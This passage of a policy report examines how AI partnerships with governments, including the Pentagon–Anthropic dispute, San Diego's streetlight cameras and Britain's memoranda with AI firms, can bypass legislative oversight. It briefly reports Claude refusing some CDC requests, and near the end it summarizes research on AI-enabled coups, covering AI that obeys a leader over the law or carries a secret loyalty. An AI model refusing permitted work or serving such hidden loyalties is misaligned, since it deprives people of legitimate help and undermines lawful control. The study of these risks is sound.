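None of the notices in the table has to explain what the military may use a system for. A committee could learn that the Pentagon was about to spend $600 million on an AI model without learning whether the contract allowed the model to select targets.

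### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, doesn't say whether this was an other transaction agreement. If it was, $200 million was well below the level at which the Pentagon must notify Congress in advance about a prototype.

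The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed the military to use the model for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. The Pentagon apparently didn't regard them as a danger at first, since it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while they were in force.

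In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Amodei gave Michael a different reason for each prohibition. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the job dependably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

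The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer would be unlikely to have time for that during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

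Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, defended the Pentagon's position after its loss in Lin's court. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

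### A notice that told Congress too little

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal papers followed on March 3, citing two laws.

One of these laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Congress passed it in 2010 and exempted these exclusions from the usual procedures for barring a contractor. But it required the secretary to explain each decision to congressional committees, including what milder measures the Pentagon had considered and why they would not work.

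Hegseth sent the committees six identical notices that didn't discuss milder measures, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless. Lin disagreed, writing that Congress's failure to ask for more information didn't show what it would have done with a proper briefing.

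A court has found that the Pentagon broke a rule meant to keep Congress informed. The missing discussion of milder measures would have been useful to lawmakers, because the obvious one was to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Lin ruled in California on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Lin also held that section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

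Anthropic lost one argument that bears directly on Congress, its claim that Trump's order to all agencies exceeded the president's powers. Lin found that the company's passing references to Congress's power of the purse weren't enough to prove that claim.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers federal purchasing more broadly, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut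 down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence in California that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim that it could. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals but perhaps not all.

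On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in effect.

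The government's position is hard to follow. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government and Anthropic were "in tune together." A day later Michael posted that the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly been using Anthropic's Mythos model.

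### When the law is the only limit

Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude this particular supplier. If suppliers accept "any lawful use," the remaining limits are legislation, the Constitution, and the Pentagon's own rules.

There is a democratic argument for this. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Under Hegseth's clause, the military would still have to obey every law Congress passes.

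The argument is weaker where Congress hasn't decided anything. For example, Congress has neither approved nor banned agencies such as the Pentagon buying phone location data. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could probably have an AI model search that data for patterns in Americans' movements. Anthropic's prohibition might have prevented this, depending on what counted as mass surveillance. Either way, a contract would have decided a question that Congress has debated for years.

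Legislation would suit some limits better than others. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons rested on how reliable Claude was in early 2026, and a newer model might be more reliable. The parties can revise a contract for each new model, but Congress may take years to amend a statute. Congress could avoid fixing the technical details in law by requiring the Pentagon to report which uses its AI agreements permit and how it tested the models for those uses.

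Lawmakers know much about Anthropic's terms because the company quarreled with the Pentagon in public and then sued. They know less about suppliers that reached agreements quietly. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater," but he runs a rival company, and Lin's order doesn't set out OpenAI's terms.

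Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disagreements with the Pentagon. If they keep future disputes private, Congress will lose a source of information that no law guaranteed it.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase out Claude. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions.

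One of those tools was Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

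Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab. His answer fits what both sides accepted in Lin's court, that Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and cannot see what the military asks it.

A congressional committee that questioned Anthropic would therefore learn little about the strike. The committee might not even have known to question Anthropic, because the military often got Claude through other companies' products. A list of the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic would not show where those products used Claude.

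The Pentagon is in a better position to answer. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk and records the scores, which Anthropic cannot see. If Maven used that version, the military may have a partial record of what its analysts asked. A committee could demand that record, the target files and the warnings that officials reportedly ignored, and subpoena them if the Pentagon refused. Members of the minority party could only request them. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

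## How do infrastructure deals and memoranda commit a state to AI?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over the military's use of Claude because the Pentagon wanted new contract terms. But when a city already owns the equipment, officials can sometimes use it for something new without changing the contract. In 2016, San Diego's council approved street lights to save energy and monitor traffic. Less than two years later, police were using video from the lights to investigate a homicide.

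A government can also move toward adopting AI before it buys anything. In 2025, British ministers signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda were not legally binding and committed no money, so Parliament had no spending to approve. Anthropic has since begun building an assistant for the government's website, in a free pilot that officials planned as a step toward a national service.

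### What San Diego's council approved

On December 13, 2016, the San Diego City Council unanimously approved an agreement with GE Current, a General Electric subsidiary. According to the City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), the agreement covered efficient LED lamps for about 8,600 street lights and sensor nodes for about 4,200. Each node had cameras, microphones, and temperature and pressure sensors. The agreement also offered financing terms for the system.

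The financing made the cameras easy to overlook. The project cost about $30 million, including $10 million for the sensors, and the city would pay it off over 13 years from energy savings, Cities Today reports. Fortune (2017) put those savings at $2.4 million a year, or about $31 million over 13 years, enough to cover the cameras as well as the lamps. A council member who looked only at the net cost would have seen lighting that paid for itself, though without the sensors the savings could have covered the project in a little over eight years.

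The council's papers did mention other uses. The ordinance listed "traffic control, parking optimization, and public safety," and a price schedule included a service called "Situational Awareness," which gave access to photos and video from the sensors. But Fortune reported that the council approved the lighting without discussing privacy, and the city described the data as anonymous. In July 2017 the council approved the $30.2 million installation. La Prensa San Diego objected in *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program* that the city had "discreetly" called the camera and microphone units "sensor nodes."

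### How the lights became police cameras

Only part of the data was anonymous. Every five minutes, each node turned its recordings into code and sent the code to the city, which let anyone use it. If a red Subaru drove past, the code gave a vehicle's size, speed and direction. The video, which showed the Subaru, stayed on the node for five days before new video overwrote it.

Police could therefore use the existing cameras, as long as they got the video within five days. The original 12-month service package already included Genetec, a company that could retrieve it. About a year and a half after the council's vote, police met with other city departments to discuss using the lights to solve crimes. They first requested footage in August 2018, and by January 2020 they had requested it in more than 200 investigations.

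Portland, Oregon, had the same hardware and software but used them only for planning and kept no video. A storage setting and a retrieval service made San Diego's streetlights useful to detectives, and city staff could use both without going back to the council.

The results gave police a strong argument for continuing. They called the lights a "game changer" and credited them with helping to solve more than 100 crimes. After one fatal crash, video showed that the driver at fault had falsely blamed the other driver, whose wife had died. Of the first 246 cases, 44 were homicides or attempted homicides and 79 were serious collisions or felony hit-and-runs. Police also used the video for less serious crimes, including 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping.

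Residents found out about the cameras late. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet, reports that officials explained them at a library more than two years after the council approved them, as fear of police access grew. It writes that crime-fighting "never came up" when the city promoted the lights. The City Attorney's Office pointed to the words "public safety" in the ordinance, but those words could just as easily have meant safer crossings and quicker ambulances.

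Police issued written rules for the video in March 2019, seven months after their first request. Only authorized staff could retrieve it, and the lights could not have facial recognition or license plate readers. Because the rules were a police department procedure, they limited officers but gave the council no control over later changes.

Council members were probably poorly informed about the cameras in 2016 and given almost no notice that detectives would use them. Cory Briggs, a lawyer who criticized the program, argued that members' later calls for a moratorium proved they had not received the information they needed, according to California Globe. City Attorney Mara Elliott's spokesperson blamed a former city attorney, Jan Goldsmith, for the contract. Goldsmith answered that Elliott had sat with the council at both votes on the ordinance.

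There is little evidence that officials used the lighting contract to hide a police project. Police took no part in choosing where the sensors went, and discussions about using them to solve crimes came long after the vote. It was also public knowledge that the lights could do more. IEEE Spectrum's *San Diego Installs Smart Streetlights to Monitor the Metropolis* described how they might recognize breaking glass or a car crash and alert police automatically. The council approved the equipment before its uses were decided, and the agreement did not require officials to return to the council when they chose one.

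The city owned the raw video and the code, but GE Current owned any further analysis it produced from the code. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticizes officials for not highlighting the opportunities the contract gave the company to mine data. GE Current told the city it had not sold any of this analysis.

### Switching the cameras off and on again

In November 2019, the City Attorney's Office told the council that the city could stop keeping video without buying out the contract, either by setting the storage time to zero or by no longer paying Genetec. In September 2020, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until an ordinance governed their use, according to a later Cities Today article.

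The ordinance that police later said did not apply to Flock's Nova passed in 2022. On August 1, 2023, the council approved cameras and plate readers on 500 street lights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). The City of San Diego (2024) says the new readers use machine learning to recognize a vehicle's distinguishing features, even when it has no plate.

The plate readers that police had ruled out in 2019 arrived four years later, but this time members knew they were voting on police surveillance. Some limits had also become stricter. The 2019 procedure let police connect the lights to gunshot detection, but the City of San Diego (2025) use policy forbids that connection and also forbids facial recognition.

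The council was in a different position in 2023 than it would have been in 2016, because police could now cite murders they had solved with the cameras and argue, as Cities Today reports, that the technology was a "force multiplier."

### What Britain's memoranda promised

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed the three memoranda over ten months.

| Company | Date | Main plans | What had followed |
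|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | AI for online government services; security research | A free pilot of an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | AI across government, possibly including justice and defense; computing infrastructure | No trials by DSIT as of March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | AI tools for scientists; a possible "Gemini for Government"; AI for schools | Many commitments still in early phases in February 2026 |

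The memoranda are short and mostly state intentions. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides said they were exploring how AI could help people find government information and services online. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers far more of the state, but often introduces possible work only with the words "may include." Under their own terms, both memoranda are voluntary and do not prejudice later procurement decisions.

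DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the most detailed safeguards. It lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments, and gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in any competition. The parties may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. This last clause matters because the Royal Free's deal with DeepMind a decade earlier had gone wrong over patient data.

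Officials had practical reasons for working closely with large suppliers. In July 2025 they announced a separate partnership in which Google Cloud would help public bodies replace outdated systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. In the UK government's *New Google partnership*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, argued that hundreds of public bodies negotiating separately lacked the "market clout" to get good terms. More than a quarter of public sector systems ran on old technology, some of it under contracts that were hard to leave, and Google's help could free departments from those contracts. But civil servants who learn cloud computing on Google's courses may come to prefer Google's products, a dependence on habit that Tillipman warned about in the OneGov deals.

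The memoranda also combine two relationships that can conflict. Google DeepMind agreed to explore offering AI to government departments and, in the same document, to give the AI Security Institute priority access to its models for research. The institute needs companies to cooperate, and the department it belonged to hoped to use their products. That could make officials reluctant to publish an awkward finding, though none of these documents shows that it has. A minister told Parliament in 2026 that the institute's work had led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models.

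### From memorandum to free pilot

The Anthropic memorandum is the clearest example of how cooperation without money can lead toward a purchase. On 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the signing, the department published DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025). It set out three stages for putting AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, into GOV.UK:

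1. "Scan," in which officials formed partnerships with AI companies to learn what the technology could do.
2. "Pilot," in 2025/26, to test whether it was useful and feasible.
3. "Scale," in 2026/27, to offer it to everyone, with the goal of "national-level procurements."

The department estimated the value of the planned pilot contract at £0, and kept that figure when it invited bids in August in DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The first version of the companion would help people find work. The contract would run for a year from October 2025, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027.

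Anthropic later announced that the department had selected it to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with job seekers. The tender notice doesn't name Anthropic, but its purpose and three-stage plan match, so it is very probably for the same project. Anthropic called the assistant one of the first major outcomes of its work with the department since the memorandum.

That doesn't prove that the memorandum won Anthropic the pilot. The department held an open competition even though the contract's value was below the threshold, and other companies with memoranda could presumably have bid. But Anthropic had spent months discussing AI in public services with the department before bids were due. The price of zero also favored companies that could afford to work for free. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, acknowledged in its notice *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement*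 (2025) that unpaid work limited participation, and told smaller firms that paid contracts would probably follow. As with the NHS data platform, only the bids and scores could show how much the earlier relationship helped.

Even a free pilot can cost the government money. A contract notice from DSIT (2026) shows that the department awarded a consultancy £99,000 in January 2026 for about two months of cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative." The notice doesn't mention Anthropic, but the initiative's name suggests the work was at least related to the pilot.

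The pilot may have needed Treasury consent because officials hoped to expand it into a national service, but that check would have come from within the government. MPs could ask about the pilot, but they would not have found Anthropic's work in a funding request.

### What ministers told Parliament

When questioned about the memoranda, ministers mainly answered that the documents committed the government to nothing. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told an MP in September 2025 that OpenAI's memorandum "does not grant access to public data or commit the Government to any expenditure," as Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) records. The memorandum's text supports this. Any later contract would need its own legal basis and budget, and OpenAI would need separate permission to use public data.

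The answer is less reassuring about where the cooperation was heading. The memorandum and the pilot in the GOV.UK project both cost nothing, so a member who waited for spending would not have seen a price until officials were ready to expand a working system. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the OpenAI agreement "very thin on detail," according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

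In March 2026, an MP asked whether the government had agreed on specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. In the reply, carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan referred to the published texts and cited examples, including the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, but gave no targets or deadlines.

Many of the plans may produce little. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the department, responding to a freedom of information request, said it had not undertaken any trials under OpenAI's memorandum. The response covered only that department, so the Ministry of Justice's work could still be real. But the July 2025 announcement was not a decision to put ChatGPT throughout Whitehall.

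Contracts with AI companies are growing, with or without memoranda. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counted more than 280 AI deals that British public bodies had signed without a competition since Labour took office. The law did not require a competition for 60% of the contracts in its dataset. OpenAI and Google were among the suppliers, but the campaign group didn't trace any contract to a memorandum. The £500 million total is also an imprecise measure of AI spending. Its largest contract is for training civil servants in leadership and management as well as AI, and it omits a £240 million Palantir contract with the Ministry of Defence because the description lacked the right keywords.

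### Free access for public research

Google DeepMind's memorandum offers British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. Publicly funded researchers would otherwise have to buy such tools or do without them. The company also announced an automated laboratory in Britain, but that is a private project. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that Google DeepMind was paying for all of it and that the government would not help run it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

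The two sides also plan to identify which scientific datasets, such as those on fusion energy, should be made ready for AI. A member of the Lords asked who would oversee access to these datasets and how the government would document it. In Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026), Lloyd replied that the work was in its early phases and named no overseer. Scientific data may contain nothing personal, so the memorandum's main safeguard on data would not necessarily apply.

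The US government is receiving similar help. In October 2026 Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. Congress's control depends partly on whether Anthropic provides cash or free use of its models. If it provides free use, lawmakers may have nothing to approve, as with the one-dollar chatbots. They might not face a cost until the three years end, if researchers who had come to rely on the models then asked for funds to keep using them.

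### How easily each commitment can be undone

The legal form of a commitment is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. San Diego's mayor could turn the cameras off despite a binding contract. Britain's memoranda are not binding, but the services and research they lead to may be hard to give up.

| Commitment | How officials could stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego's sensors | Set video storage to zero, or switch the cameras off | Payments for the equipment, and police requests to restore it |
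| The British memoranda | Stop cooperating | Any contracts signed since, and research built on free tools |
| The GOV.UK pilot | Let it end, by 1 April 2027 at the latest | Software and staff experience built around Claude |
| A national GOV.UK assistant, if the government buys one | Replace the supplier or withdraw the service | Members of the public who depend on it |

San Diego could switch the cameras off without losing its savings, which came from the lamps. If the city had relied on the sensors for income or to run its traffic signals, the mayor's order would have been much more disruptive.

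A change of government in Britain tested how firm the memoranda were. The new administration disbanded DSIT in July 2026, and the House of Lords pressed it to explain its plans for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Successor ministers can abandon the memoranda without owing compensation. The companies can also leave, so a scientist who builds a project on Google DeepMind's tools has no guarantee of access even for the full 36 months.

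The GOV.UK assistant will be easiest to drop before it opens to everyone. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can maintain the system by itself. This should reduce technical lock-in, but the assistant runs on Claude, and even if civil servants can maintain the software around the model, they will still need a supplier for the model itself. The public tender notice gave no price for the years after the pilot. MPs could ask for that price, and for the pilot's results, before ministers sign a contract for a national service.

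## Do these partnerships weaken democratic control as AI becomes more capable?

Parliament loses little by never voting on a free assistant that helps people find work. But systems with far more influence over people's lives could later reach officials through the same kind of partnership, without a vote, and that is the larger worry. AI agents can do work that governments once had to hire people for, and legislatures have usually had some say over hiring.

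Whether a partnership weakens oversight is a separate question from whether its tool does harm. Baltimore's Board of Estimates voted for the 2020 surveillance flights, and a court then found them probably unconstitutional. Parliament didn't vote on the Royal Free's deal with DeepMind, which broke the law, yet the hospital said the app was getting faster treatment to patients. A city that gets a useful tool without a vote may be better off, but its council has still lost some control, because it couldn't have stopped a dangerous tool.

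### More work under the same exemption

The argument that these deals will matter more over time has four steps:

1. Legislatures control executives partly by controlling how much they can spend and how many people they can employ.
2. Partnerships give executives new capabilities without a matching request for money or staff.
3. More capable AI does more work for each dollar and each official.
4. The same exemption from a vote therefore gives executives more power each year.

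Suppose a city council votes only on contracts above $500,000, and a person who watches camera footage costs $100,000 a year. The police could hire a contractor to supply five such people without a vote. If software does one person's work for $10,000, the police could buy the work of 50 people without a vote. If that price then halves every year, five years later they could buy the work of 1,600 under the same threshold, and if the software is free, the threshold sets no limit.

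Control over money varies a lot between countries, as the contrast between Congress and the House of Commons showed. Control over staff gets less attention, but it has limited governments in ways not written into law. A police chief who wanted officers to follow every resident would need more officers than any council would fund, so the council never had to ban the practice.

Government employees can also restrain their own bosses. The law professor Jon Michaels makes this point in *Constitutional Coup* (2017), which argues that privatization undermines the separation of powers, according to Pojanowski's *Introduction to Book Symposium*. Notice & Comment's *Constitutional Coup, Privatization, and the Federal False Claims Act* summarizes his argument that agency leaders who can turn to contractors gain power at the expense of career officials. A contractor who wants another contract may be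 less willing to object to a bad order than an official with a secure job.

The claim that partnerships involve no request for funding or approval best fits free and one-dollar deals. It fits San Francisco's donated police center poorly, because the supervisors voted on it, and military AI poorly, because Congress appropriates the money. In other cases the request came late. The NHS paid Palantir £1 in 2020, and its staff were already using the company's software when it signed a contract worth up to £330 million three years later.

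Even an agency that pays full price may not have to ask legislators for anything new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) explains that the government cannot add new targets or issue new directives to companies during the current lapse of Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. But an agency needs "just a procurement contract" to buy Americans' data from a broker. The executive has to go back to Congress to renew a law that expires, but not to buy data with money already in an agency's budget.

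AI can now do more work per dollar, but there is little evidence from these cases of how much more the agencies got done. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, which would have taken many more analysts without it. In Baltimore, though, 15 to 25 people still traced pixels for the police, and Denver never compared its results with those of a city without cameras. Where vendors charge for these systems, spending could also rise if usage grows faster than prices fall, which would bring some of the systems back above the thresholds.

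The cases cannot show the last step, that the same exemption gives officials more power each year. Testing this would require following one exemption for several years and recording what officials did under it, such as how many people each officer searched for and what happened to those people. The cases come from different places with different rules, and many are known only because a journalist or campaigner exposed them.

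Government purchases of phone location data are the closest thing to a test of whether these partnerships weaken democratic control as AI improves. Border officials bought such data in 2019, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought the same kind in 2025, along with a tool for identifying faces. Congress voted on neither purchase. But lawmakers can also narrow exemptions from oversight while AI improves. Montana restricted such purchases in 2025, and San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance after the dispute over its street lights.

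More capable AI doesn't always give the state more power. A chatbot that drafts better emails, for example, doesn't give a health department more power over the public. The argument that these partnerships weaken democratic control as AI improves is much stronger for systems that find people, track them, or help decide whom to arrest or attack. For those systems, it is a reasonable forecast, and a legislature would be unwise to wait for proof.

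### What Congress can't see inside secret systems

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is concerned with what legislators can find out. Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about AI in national security, and a podcast of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses its central image. The outer box is the secrecy that has always surrounded national security work. The inner box is the AI system, whose results even its users may be unable to explain.

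Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and describes what this could mean for Congress. Members might not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did without human direction, or whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks gives the example of an autonomous cyber system, which could commit a hostile act that nobody intended and start an armed conflict before Congress had considered the matter.

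Private suppliers make both national security AI and the government's secret use of it harder to scrutinize. Deeks predicts that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train these systems, especially when a contractor did the training. She also warns that companies could be careless or untruthful about that data, overstate how reliable their systems are, or refuse to share their algorithms with the government. Even officials who wanted to answer a committee's questions honestly might then be unable to. Vendors of ordinary city software were often just as vague about training data in the GovAI Coalition's factsheets.

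Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that Congress would oversee AI well even with better access. The laws that require presidents to report covert operations or the use of force were written for particular events. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, so members would have to choose which of its many results to hear about. They and their staff might also lack the expertise to judge those results. And they may not want to examine them closely, since both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

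Deeks writes that so far only the executive has set substantive rules for its use of national security AI. Some of those rules are vague. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but Patel points out that it doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who does.

Secrecy is partly a choice, though. Congress has required the government to review important rulings of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions. Patel takes this as evidence that agencies could reveal more about their AI than people assume. Legislators can also ask what a contract permits, who used the system and on whom without understanding how the model works. The double black box is a serious problem with a targeting system, but it explains much less about Denver, where the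 council knew roughly what plate readers did and still couldn't switch them off.

### Companies that help and companies that resist

Governments relied on private companies for surveillance long before they bought AI from them. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws on an earlier article by Michaels to describe several informal deals. During World War II, Western Union began giving US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables. According to the chapter, this continued for thirty years after the war without any legal basis, until a Senate committee exposed it in 1976. Western Union began cooperating informally again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

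AT&T began helping the National Security Agency within days of the start of the agency's new surveillance program in October 2001, though the program had no clear legal basis until 2008. One of AT&T's engineers later revealed a room at the company that seemed to exist only to copy internet traffic.

Michaels calls this use of companies "deputization." The law often lets a business collect, keep and share personal information more freely than an agency can, and people tell businesses things they wouldn't tell the police. Michaels also explains in *Tech Giants at the Crossroads* (2018) that companies find it hard to say no because the government regulates them and buys from them, and because none of them wants to be blamed for an attack it might have helped prevent. At least one phone company claimed that it lost government contracts after refusing to help the National Security Agency.

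In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, says he thinks companies often restrain the government instead. They insist on proper legal process and go to court, design products that are harder to spy on, and campaign for new laws. A company that fights a demand can help legislators by bringing it to the attention of Congress and the courts. In 2016, for instance, Microsoft sued over orders that barred it, often indefinitely, from telling customers about government searches. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines the next year. Rozenshtein also sees harm to democracy when a company's design choices block surveillance that the law allows.

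Technology companies sometimes cooperate with law enforcement and sometimes resist. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each handed over at least some information in response to about 80% of US law enforcement requests. Apple had complied with court orders to help unlock phones at least seventy times before it began fighting them. *Cooperation or Resistance?* concludes that a company's behavior depends on incentives such as its business model and recent bad publicity, and can change when those incentives change.

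Those incentives look weaker for most vendors in this field. The companies Rozenshtein studied hold data about their own customers, and some of those customers left after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. Flock's customers include the police, and the drivers its plate readers record can't protest by cancelling a subscription. Palantir would probably lose more business by refusing a government's request than by granting it.

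Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, applies the idea to companies that build systems for immigration enforcement. In *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026), she describes "a code-based Leviathan" that looks legal but operates outside the usual democratic channels. One example is Palantir's ImmigrationOS, the subject of Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2026). Here the company is building the government's tool rather than standing between the government and the public's data. ICE has sought to give Palantir sole-source contracts for related work, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers press DHS, ICE over Palantir surveillance tools*.

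### When a ruler needs fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader could seize power illegally with far fewer people if AI could do their work. People who seize power this way have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, stall or warn the public.

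The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into systems that the government then uses. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as hacking or military planning.

Past surveillance scandals show why the number of people involved matters. An engineer revealed AT&T's secret room, and Snowden, a contractor, revealed NSA surveillance programs. Any of the analysts who followed people across Baltimore could have called a reporter. If software had done the tracing, fewer people would have known about it and had the chance to object.

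Partnerships increase the risk of a coup because they can let a president gain staff without asking Congress for money. Asking Congress to fund thousands of new officials who answered only to the White House would start a fight, but a president might not have to ask if a company supplied AI agents that did the same work for a dollar. Limits on partnerships alone wouldn't prevent a coup, because a legislature could knowingly pay for such a system or a government could build one itself.

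None of the cases shows a leader using AI to get around officials who refused to cooperate. The systems in these cases still need people to install them, check their results and act on them. New Orleans had a list of 3,900 people, for example, but police still had to make any arrests. The argument is mainly about future systems that can act by themselves, above all in the military. Developers can also train AI to refuse illegal orders and to log what its users ask for, and those logs might be better evidence than a frightened employee's testimony. Whether a government's AI does either depends on what the supplier builds and what the contract requires, which legislators often don't get to see.

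### What legislators can still do

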